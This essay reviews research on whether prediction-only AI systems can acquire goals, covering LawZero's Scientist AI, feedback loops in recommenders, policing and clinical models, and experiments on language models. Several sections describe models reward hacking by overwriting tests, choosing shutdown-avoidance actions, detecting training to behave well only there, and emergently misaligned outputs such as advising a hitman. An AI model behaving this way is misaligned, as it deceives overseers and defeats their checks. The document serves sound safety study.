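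Suppose medical textbooks have repeated the same mistake for decades, and nobody in the field has run a trial. In one network, "X is true" might mean that X is the network's best estimate of the facts, while in another it means "a reputable source would say X". Both would fit the textbooks equally well, but only the first could reveal the mistake. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it has worked out rather than only what a person would say.

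Bengio and colleagues argue that their data would favour variables with the intended meaning. A variable representing a hidden fact has to fit translations, paraphrases, contradictory claims, measurements and statements from many sources, and one with the wrong meaning would usually explain these less efficiently. The Explainer's reasons also have to improve the predictions, so a plausible reason that didn't support its conclusion would raise the loss.

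This argument is good where measurements exist, because reputable sources sometimes disagree with them, but it is much weaker where the data contain only people's opinions. The paper calls the relevant assumptions empirical and suggests testing them with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about someone's claim. If the Predictor did learn to treat "true" as "reputable sources say so", it could make the same mistake on every safety question that experts get wrong, and shared errors of this kind weaken the rarity argument.

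In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) concedes that the design doesn't fully solve the problem. He says such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie, so people could trust it when it was highly confident. The 2026 paper supports this by showing that unjustified confidence becomes very rare with enough training. But the result assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on the questions people will actually ask. The paper also leaves open whether the network could contain knowledge it can't express in words.

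### What the proof leaves out

Bengio and colleagues list several things that their safety argument doesn't cover:

- There is no finished method for sorting text into claims and facts.
- An honest Predictor can cause harm by being wrong, for example if clinics report their cases late.
- People can misuse accurate answers.
- Developers can build agents that use the Predictor to choose actions.
- Several Predictors may interact in ways that make them less safe together.
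- Attackers may tamper with the training data or write questions designed to mislead the system.

The argument also works only if the ideal reasoner's own guardrail is safe over a whole deployment. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, because many small risks can add up. For example, a guardrail with α set at 0.02 would release 1,000 answers that each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01. If those effects added together, the odds of that harm would end up about 22,000 times as high.

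The designers also have to specify the right harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition good enough to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition is enough because only the guardrail uses it, and training never rewards or punishes the Predictor based on whether the harm occurs.

LawZero says in its public explanation that the training "does not produce a schemer". This claim is stronger than the theorem, which only limits the probability of a dangerous Predictor, and only under its assumptions. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper more cautiously as a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

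### Outside criticism

Some critics object that a predictor with no goals can still give dangerous advice. If a user asks how to cure cancer, the most accurate answer might include building a powerful agent to do the research. The guardrail is supposed to block such an answer, but someone who wanted the plan could remove the guardrail or connect the Predictor to an agent. Bengio accepts that people could do this and says that preventing it requires political agreements as well as technical work.

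Another criticism, aimed at the 2025 version by Bengio and colleagues, is that a system can't learn causes just by observing. If people who take a certain drug are often ill, the drug may be making them ill, or they may be taking it because they are ill. An agent could run a trial to find out. Others reply that a passive learner can still use the order of events and what people have written about causes. The data for the 2026 design would also include the results of past trials, and the scaffold could gather more information. The objection is therefore more convincing if it is only that the Predictor would learn more slowly than an agent.

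In April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems as well as more honest. Wiblin doubted this, because AI companies would then have a strong reason to invest in the design. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to existing methods. Other critics fear that the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions.

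Bengio also said he had extended the design to agents. The Predictor would estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal, and the system would use these estimates to choose an action. He expects to prove similar guarantees for this version. It would address the objection that customers want agents, but the system as a whole would no longer only predict, and the 2026 theorem doesn't cover it.

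### Evidence so far

No test of a trained Predictor appears to have been published since the paper's release in July 2026. LawZero's *Research* page lists none, but it also omits the safety paper, so it may be missing others. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. This suggests that the work is still at an early stage.

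The same page does list one experiment on ordinary language models that bears on the worry about deception. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence. The researchers either masked part of the activity, which imitates a training technique called dropout, or added random noise, which developers sometimes do when a model is in use. The models could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell masking from noise.

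The researchers suggest that a model might use such signals to recognise when it is in training, which an inner optimiser would need to do to behave well only during training. The experiment shows that the information can be available to a network, but not that any model uses it to deceive people. The researchers also tested models trained in the usual way, so the experiment doesn't show whether LawZero's training would produce a Predictor with a hidden goal.

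## Do deployed predictors learn from the effects of their own predictions?

LawZero designed its training so that the effects of a prediction can never reach the Predictor. But the operators of many predictors already in use retrain them, or choose between versions of them, using records that earlier predictions helped to create. Whether this leads a system to steer events depends on how the effects of its predictions get back into it.

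A news app might predict which article each reader will click, put that article at the top of the page, and retrain its model every night on the day's clicks. Readers click partly because of what the model put at the top, so its outputs affect its next training set. But as in the bank-run example, retraining on recorded outcomes doesn't reward the model for making people easier to predict.

The company might also run twenty versions of the model on separate groups of readers and keep the most accurate ones. As with the newspaper chain that kept its most accurate forecaster, this favours versions that make people easier to predict, in this case by narrowing their interests.

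The company might instead train the model to get as many clicks as possible over the next month, in which case it is no longer a prediction-only system. The training program then credits today's recommendation with clicks it produces three weeks later, so it directly rewards changing readers in ways that lead to more clicks.

### Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's experiments

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which learning algorithms exploit this kind of influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. The problem they studied is that a system that ignores an opportunity to raise its score through influence under one training method may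 start using it after a seemingly harmless change to the training.

In the first of two very small tests, a system predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the system predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 from it in the next round. A system that only tries to get the current round right would never predict more than 0.5 for B.

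Systems trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at the same time. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the systems often learned to predict too high a number for B.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

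| Previous move | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and lowers it by a full point in the next. The agent learned only from its current reward, so it should have defected every time, even though constant cooperation earns more. Cooperation counts as failure because it means effects on later rounds have shaped the agent's behaviour. Agents with ordinary training almost never cooperated, but agents with population-based training often did, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent.

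Some agents failed even when replacement took place after every round, so that selection depended only on the current reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher than a habitual defector's. Selection then favours cooperators, although cooperating lowers their reward in the current round.

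The same effect appeared in Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward for each action, without any population or selection. The agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its records of cooperation followed cooperation and most of its records of defection followed defection. This made defecting look worse than it was. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the agent started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and the first round treated the previous move as cooperation. Without these conditions, the agent always learned to defect.

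These agents were too simple to plan. In the population experiments, each was a single number that set its probability of defecting. Their apparent investment in the future came entirely from training.

### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and articles on ten topics. At each step a reader arrived, and a small neural network predicted how likely the reader was to click each article. The program used these probabilities to draw the top article at random. Seeing a topic in the top position always increased that type of reader's interest in it. Readers also became more likely to return if the top article interested them. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader.

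One experiment ran 20 trials of 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training that selected for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and those interests changed more overall.

Part of that could reflect better prediction, since a more accurate recommender shows people more of what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. The selected recommenders caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below 60%, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could benefit from the opportunity.

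The simulation can't show how large the effect would be on a real site. Krueger and colleagues wrote the influence on readers into the program. The pattern also held only if the types of reader were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual interests. The simulation is better evidence that selection can add to a shift already happening.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates each system through several copies of the environment, so if a system makes the next round easier, the benefit goes to whichever system takes its place. This removed nearly all the unwanted behaviour in the two small tests, although cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time in one setting with ten agents. It also prevented every Q-learning failure. In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to the shift under population-based training,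 and it slowed learning when population-based training wasn't used. The audiences in the different copies grew less alike, so a recommender that suited one audience might not suit the next.

### Real recommenders

Retraining creates the same loop outside simulations. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) cites work by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt showing that recommendation algorithms can create self-reinforcing loops between users' behaviour and the algorithms' training data. Many recommenders are also rewarded for influencing users, because their operators want engagement. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a system designed to maximise engagement, whose recommendations also shift people's opinions.

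Opinions can shift without any such reward. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) points to evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when the recommendations are random. Random recommendations serve no goal, but if people come to prefer what they were shown, a model retrained on their clicks will show them more of it.

Users can also weaken the loop. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, users who understand that content influences them can limit how much their opinions change by consuming less of what the system recommends, and still get some benefit from the platform. This result comes from mathematical analysis and simulation, so it doesn't show how many real users would do this.

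Developers could instead penalise the system for changing people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to estimate, before deployment, how a recommender would shift users' preferences. The study covered myopic recommenders, which consider only the immediate response, and recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. The penalty kept preference shifts much closer to those the researchers had defined as safe.

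However, a penalty on unwanted changes in people's preferences gives the system an incentive to influence what they prefer. Krueger and colleagues would often rather remove the incentive to change preferences than add one to preserve them, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as new evidence. A recommender with a strong enough incentive to preserve readers' preferences might hide that evidence from them.

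### When a prediction comes true for the wrong reason

Many US cities have adopted systems that predict where and when crime will be high. Police send more patrols to those places, and the patrols record more crime there. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, point out that the prediction can come true without any change in the amount of crime, as long as the police notice more of it.

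In a simple model of retraining such a system, two districts each have recorded crime proportional to actual crime times the number of patrols, and each month's patrols are divided in proportion to the previous month's records. If actual crime is equal but the first records split 60 to 40, patrols and records will keep that split indefinitely. If one district has 10% more crime and patrols start out equal, its share of the patrols will reach 72% after ten months and 95% after thirty. The forecasts of recorded crime may look good throughout. The system gets no reward for this concentration, and a spreadsheet using the same rule would produce it too.

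King and Mertens explain why people may fail to notice that a prediction is self-fulfilling. In their thought experiment, a software bug makes crime predictions essentially random, and several police captains use them for a month. One sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. They record more crime there, so she concludes that the predictions are good. Another changes which officers patrol the hotspots, but not how many. She finds that the predictions don't match the crime figures and starts looking for the fault. A third keeps officers away from the hotspots to reduce their stress, and she also sees the predictions fail.

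The first captain has made what King and Mertens describe as an error without an error signal. Two kinds of feedback can follow. She may grow more confident in the predictions and rely on them more, even if they never improve. Or the developers may add her crime figures to the training data, which changes the predictions. The model can learn from the effects of its predictions only through the second kind, but the first can do damage on its own.

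There is experimental evidence that predictions based on no information can come true. King and Mertens describe a 1960s study in which researchers told teachers that certain pupils would soon make remarkable intellectual progress. The researchers had chosen these pupils, about 20% of the children, at random. Eight months later, they had gained significantly more on an IQ test than the others. Later reviewers cautioned against overstating the size of such effects, but knowledge of the pupils can't explain why this prediction came true.

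### Accurate medical models that harm patients

A clinical model can cause harm even if nobody ever updates it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified hospital that first treats either everyone or no one, then adopts a prediction model and treats only patients whose predicted probability of some outcome is above a threshold.

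In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get treatment, because they tend to die sooner. But they are the ones who would have benefited, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. This measure can mislead them. In an invented example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones.

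| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 50% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model looks better because more of the patients it ranked low have died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, with two groups of patients, the AUC never falls if the treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it only to the group with the better prognosis. Their simulations in a preprint of the paper (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) included harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

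Conversely, if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and save them, those patients no longer die at the predicted rate, and the model's AUC may fall. A hospital that kept whichever model was most accurate in live use could therefore reject the helpful one and keep the harmful one. The selection path can work this way even if the model doesn't understand hospitals or have any goals involving them.

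Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is a better warning sign in the cancer example. The model learned from past records that half of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months, but only 30% do now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it can't have changed treatment in any way that affected outcomes. But retraining would remove the warning, because the new version would correctly predict 30%, and the hospital would continue to withhold treatment.

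*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. In its imagined example, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, retraining lowers the prediction for similar patients to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital can't tell from its own records.

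*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would weaken the feedback loop but leave the model less data to learn from. The method works only if the hospital's records show which decisions the model affected.

### Markets and published AI forecasts

In markets, belief in a forecast can make it either true or false. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a news report that a model expects oil to rise by $20 next week. Traders buy immediately, and the price may go well past the forecast. Retraining on such episodes would teach a model how traders react, and it could use that knowledge to forecast honestly or to manipulate traders.

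The same reasoning applies to AI systems that publish forecasts of elections, conflicts or company results, though there is much less evidence about how these forecasts affect events. The forecasts can affect later versions of a system only if developers train it on questions whose outcomes they influenced, or keep whichever version performs best on live questions.

Selection of this kind rewards only influence that makes forecasts more accurate. Suppose one forecaster announces an 80% chance that a power grid will fail, and engineers respond by repairing it. The forecaster gets a Brier penalty of 0.64, while a rival that announced 10% gets 0.01. If the developers keep the rival, they penalise a useful warning. After many rounds, they may end up with forecasters that rarely issue warnings people act on, even though no forecaster had the goal of withholding them.

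The table gives the position for each type of system.

| System | Can effects reach the model? | Does that reward influence? | Does the harm described above require a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Yes, through retraining on clicks | Yes, if the operator selects versions on live results or trains for long-term engagement | No, retraining and people's habit of following recommendations are enough |
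| Crime forecast | Yes, if police records enter the training data | Not through retraining alone | No, extra patrols record extra crime |
| Clinical model, never updated | No | No | No, the treatment rule causes it |
| Clinical model, retrained | Yes, through patient records | Only if hospitals also select models for live accuracy | No, withheld treatment is enough |
| Published AI forecaster | Only if developers train or select on outcomes it influenced | Selection can, retraining alone does not | No, selection alone could discourage useful warnings |

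### How to tell steering from plain feedback

Feedback can cause all of these harms even when a system has no goal, so evidence of harm alone doesn't show that the system is steering. Researchers can start by checking whether its predictions have any effect. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some hospitals or teams use the model and others don't. Such trials are expensive and can take years, during which the model may become outdated.

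A trial can also miss some self-fulfilling predictions. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because of a prognosis, and a patient who would have died anyway dies sooner, death rates at the end of the trial may not differ.

The equivalent for recommenders is to measure how far people's preferences move from a baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing the preferences expected under a system with those expected under a reference system, then limiting both the difference at any one step and the total over time. Where researchers can't observe preferences directly, they can compare what people choose in the same fixed situation. The result depends on the baseline, since readers' interests also change without a recommender. This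 method also measures only the amount of influence, and plain feedback could produce a large amount.

Researchers can isolate the effect of selection by comparing equally accurate systems that were trained differently, as Krueger and colleagues did. Suppose football makes up 20% of what people read on a news site. After six months, it makes up 21% for readers shown articles in random order, 34% for readers given recommendations by a model retrained on clicks, and 45% for readers given recommendations by an equally accurate model that the company had also selected on live results. Ordinary recommendation and retraining would then account for about 13 percentage points, and selection for another 11. The company would have to repeat the comparison with many models, because a single model could have drifted towards football by chance.

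A more direct test would be a simulation in which football fans are the easiest readers to predict in one set of runs and opera fans are the easiest in another. If selection favours steering, the audience should drift towards football in the first set and opera in the second, even when both sets begin with the same readers. Plain feedback should mostly amplify whatever interests were strongest at the start. Researchers could also look for predictions that are worse than the system could easily have made but that make later predictions easier, like the high predictions for B.

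Even a clear positive result could come from selection among simple models, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. To test whether the network itself contains a goal, researchers could stop training a model that steers readers towards football, then tell it that opera fans have become easier to predict. If it kept promoting football, it would probably have learned a fixed habit. Switching to opera would be much stronger evidence that it searches internally for whatever raises its score.

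## What trained language models show about goals learned from text

A recommender can learn to steer readers because it is trained on the clicks its recommendations receive. A language model trained once on a fixed collection of text gets no such feedback, so any goal it formed would have to come from the text or from learning to predict it. Researchers have looked for such goals by changing how the training text describes AI, training models on bad examples, and examining the activity inside networks.

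A model could produce the same threatening sentence for several reasons, so the results are easy to misread. The sentence may reflect a lasting goal of the model's own, which should affect its output in every document, or the goal of a character it is predicting, which should disappear when the character does. The model may also be able to plan without having a goal of its own, in which case it will plan towards whatever goal the prompt supplies. A goal found in a chatbot may come from post-training, so only base models provide direct evidence about what training on prediction alone produces.

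### Base models and text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on text that described AI in different ways. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text after a filter removed about 9% of it, mainly documents that discussed AI or portrayed hostile non-human minds. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic news articles, research papers and stories about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. These synthetic documents made up about 1% of the total. The AI chose a harmful action in one model's documents and an acceptable one in the other's.

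Tice and colleagues then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was harmful but would help with almost any goal, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers left the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to those scenarios too.

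| Training text | Harmful choices in covered scenarios | Harmful choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' choices. But the extra documents about harmful AI raised the rate of harmful choices by only six percentage points, from 45% to 51%, and didn't raise it in scenarios they didn't cover. A model that picked at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so both rates may reflect uncertainty more than hostility. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which extended to new scenarios.

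These results apply directly to prediction-only systems, but they are about a character the model predicts. Tice and colleagues describe their test as measuring how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave. If the model had acquired its own drive to avoid shutdown, that drive should also affect what it writes as a ship's captain or a tax inspector, which the main test didn't examine. The models also only had to choose between two written options, and they were too small for realistic tests that required carrying out a plan.

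An Anthropic experiment came closer to measuring behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues took models that had only been pre-trained and trained them further on invented documents about Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose, such as overwriting a test so that any program passes. Some models learned from documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and others from documents in which Claude never reward hacks. The documents discussed the behaviour without giving examples of it.

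In the largest model, documents about a reward-hacking Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents about a well-behaved Claude lowered it to 3.5%. A smaller model, Haiku, showed a similar pattern, although one model in the study showed no increase. The share of the largest model's responses in which it reasoned about maximising reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the first set of documents. It rose to 2.2% after the second set, some of which claimed that serving the user is the best way to get reward.

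At this stage the models had only learned to predict text, so the experiment shows that descriptions of a chatbot are enough to change how a predictor continues that chatbot's work. It doesn't show that the predictor itself wants reward, because the documents said that Claude wants it, and an accurate continuation of Claude's work would include that motive.

Other evidence also suggests base models mostly imitate. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with records of people's behaviour and found that the base model matched people better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. This held whether the post-trained models were trained to follow instructions or to reason. Training on prediction should produce a close match to people in general, but such a match can't rule out a goal that affects only rare situations.

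### Whether later training removes the effect

Some critics fear that the AI Futures Project's published scenarios about advanced AI could make future AI systems hostile. The group replies that pre-training has only a minor influence on a finished model's values. Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be, even though murderous robots are common in fiction. It also seems to have Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most writers of internet text don't share.

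The group criticizes the experiment by Hu and colleagues for training a finished base model on a concentrated set of documents, which makes the documents much more prominent than they would be if scattered through pre-training. The group also points out that even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

The second criticism is largely right. After training that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on text about a reward-hacking Claude tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of coding tasks, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary model. More realistic post-training reduced this to about zero. It also removed the increase in deception, except under one method, where deceptive reasoning rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. Smaller effects on reward hacking and on flattering political answers sometimes remained.

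However, Hu and colleagues also found that a tendency can still affect later learning after it is no longer visible. They gave models post-training that left almost no sign of reward-seeking, then rewarded them for cheating in a simple environment. All the models learned to cheat, but those earlier trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude wrote much more about seeking reward.

The first criticism applies less to the four models trained from scratch, because their documents were present throughout pre-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four the same post-training and added an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action in 34% of the covered scenarios, while the one with extra documents about well-behaved AI did so in 9%. But the model with extra documents about harmful AI chose it less often than the model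 trained on ordinary text. It is hard to see why ordinary post-training would have reversed the order of these two models if the documents about harmful AI had instilled a lasting harmful goal.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kind of document on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers used 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. They left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect. On questions similar to the documents, the models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, and it was not significant on average in tasks that required a series of actions. On one test of concern for people's wellbeing, the model trained on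 documents about harmful AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

Text can have more influence when later training leaves something undecided. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given the same fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended character. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how firmly a model holds such values. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships according to a charter of fairness rules. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

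When they tested the model on cases where the two differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the right answer was a cheaper crew that the charter ruled out. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

This reversal makes sense because training that lowers the loss will favour the rule that fits more examples. "Choose the cheapest crew" fits all of them, while "follow the charter" now fails on 2%. The result is some evidence against the idea that a motive learned from text will resist being trained away, since this one lost most of its influence as soon as it made the model's answers less accurate. It also shows that a model's statements about its motives can be a poor guide to its choices. However, the model had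 already been through two rounds of fine-tuning, and most conditions in the study had only one training run.

Post-training can also have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered.

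The AI Futures Project therefore has a good case about chatbots, at least when the text about AI is an ordinary part of pre-training. But a prediction-only system never receives the later training that would remove the effect, so the results from base models are the relevant ones. One reader objected to the group's argument, saying that a chatbot may fall back on characters from pre-training in situations its later training didn't cover. None of the experiments above tests that directly.

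### Hostility learned from narrow examples

In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad examples from one narrow area makes it harmful in unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended enslaving humans, and one suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. GPT-4o gave no such answers before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

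The result depended on what the flawed code implied about its author. When the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the same code didn't make the model broadly hostile. This fits the idea that the model predicts what a certain kind of author would write. A person who secretly puts flaws in someone else's program is probably malicious, so training on thousands of such examples makes the model more likely to predict a malicious author in general. But someone who supplies flawed code because a teacher asked for it gives no reason to expect bad medical advice.

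Betley and colleagues also tested a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After fine-tuning on the insecure code, it answered every question with code, so the researchers put the questions inside a small web program. In that setting it gave misaligned answers much more often than a base model fine-tuned on secure code, and more often than the post-trained version of the same model. The exact rates are hard to interpret because a line of code that displays "join my cult" is both a security flaw and a sign of hostility.

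This is the most relevant result for prediction-only systems, because the fine-tuning only taught the model to predict recorded code. Nobody rewarded the model for causing harm at any stage, yet it became more likely to produce hostile text on other subjects. A developer could accidentally cause something similar by updating a predictor on a narrow dataset with many dishonest authors.

How often emergent misalignment occurs is in dispute. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases the model learned its task before it became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance. Betley and colleagues, who tracked the smaller post-trained Qwen model during training, had concluded that early stopping was unlikely to work. The two studies used different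 models and measures, so both conclusions could be correct for the models tested.

Several teams have looked inside networks for the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into recurring patterns. The researchers trained it on the GPT-4o base model's activity while that model processed its pre-training text. The pattern that did most to push the finished model towards misalignment was strongest when the base model processed quotes from morally questionable characters.

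Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did similar work on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening single patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a pre-trained model's activity on a test question can help predict how misaligned its answer will be after narrow fine-tuning.

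Together, these studies are good evidence that models learn villainous behaviour in pre-training and that fine-tuning draws it out. Changing the pre-training text doesn't easily prevent this, though. All four models by Tice and colleagues became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad examples, including the one trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI. In a small artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of one kind of behaviour in pre-training and found that it had little effect on how widely misalignment spread from an easy task. Human writing contains so many villains that stories about AI may make little difference.

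After fine-tuning, the hostile character appears without being prompted, so it looks more like a lasting property of the system. But praise for the Nazis, advice to take expired medicine and a plan to enslave humanity don't serve a common aim, and Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed". They also trained models that misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt, so good behaviour on ordinary prompts doesn't prove that the character is absent.

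### How misaligned models describe themselves

A system hiding a harmful goal would have a reason to describe itself as harmless. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked emergently misaligned models about themselves. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then realigned the models with correct answers or secure code. They call their starting models "base models", but these were post-trained chatbots, so the results are not direct evidence about systems trained only to predict.

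At each stage the researchers scored the models' answers for harm from 0 to 1, keeping the worst of ten answers to each question. They also asked the models whether they were harmless or harmful and which of several actions they would prefer. The models trained on wrong trivia answers described themselves as much more harmful than the original models did, and chose harmful intentions 92% of the time. Across all the models, harm in the answers correlated with harm in the self-descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

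After realignment, the trivia models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, but the harm in their answers fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. A user who relied on these ratings would have thought the smaller models were safer than they were.

The frank answers are evidence against a hidden schemer in these models. An openly villainous character would probably describe itself as harmful, and a few hundred correct trivia answers changed most of that description. But choosing a harmful intention in a questionnaire is only producing text. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a consistent gap, across a range of recent language models, between the preferences researchers could measure and what the models would act to obtain. The study left out the newest leading models because of their cost. If the gap is general, a model's stated preference for power is weak evidence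 that it will work to get power.

### Planning and goals inside the network

Arghal and colleagues summarise earlier work on what networks represent internally. A network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, which affected its predictions. Other studies found that language models can choose a later word before producing the words that lead up to it.

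Both findings can be explained without a goal. The Othello network must track where the pieces are to predict the next legal move, but its training did not reward a win by either player. Because human poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line that leads to it, a network that works out the likely rhyme first will predict the line better. This doesn't reduce its accuracy on the current word, so even a myopic predictor could do it.

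In their grid-world study, Arghal and colleagues looked for plans as well as maps in GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. They trained a small network to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. Using activity recorded after the model had finished reasoning, the network got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using activity recorded before any reasoning, it got the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. That early activity therefore contained some information about a longer plan, but not a detailed one.

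The internal map also helped explain the model's mistakes. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the blurred map the researchers recovered from the model's activity. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

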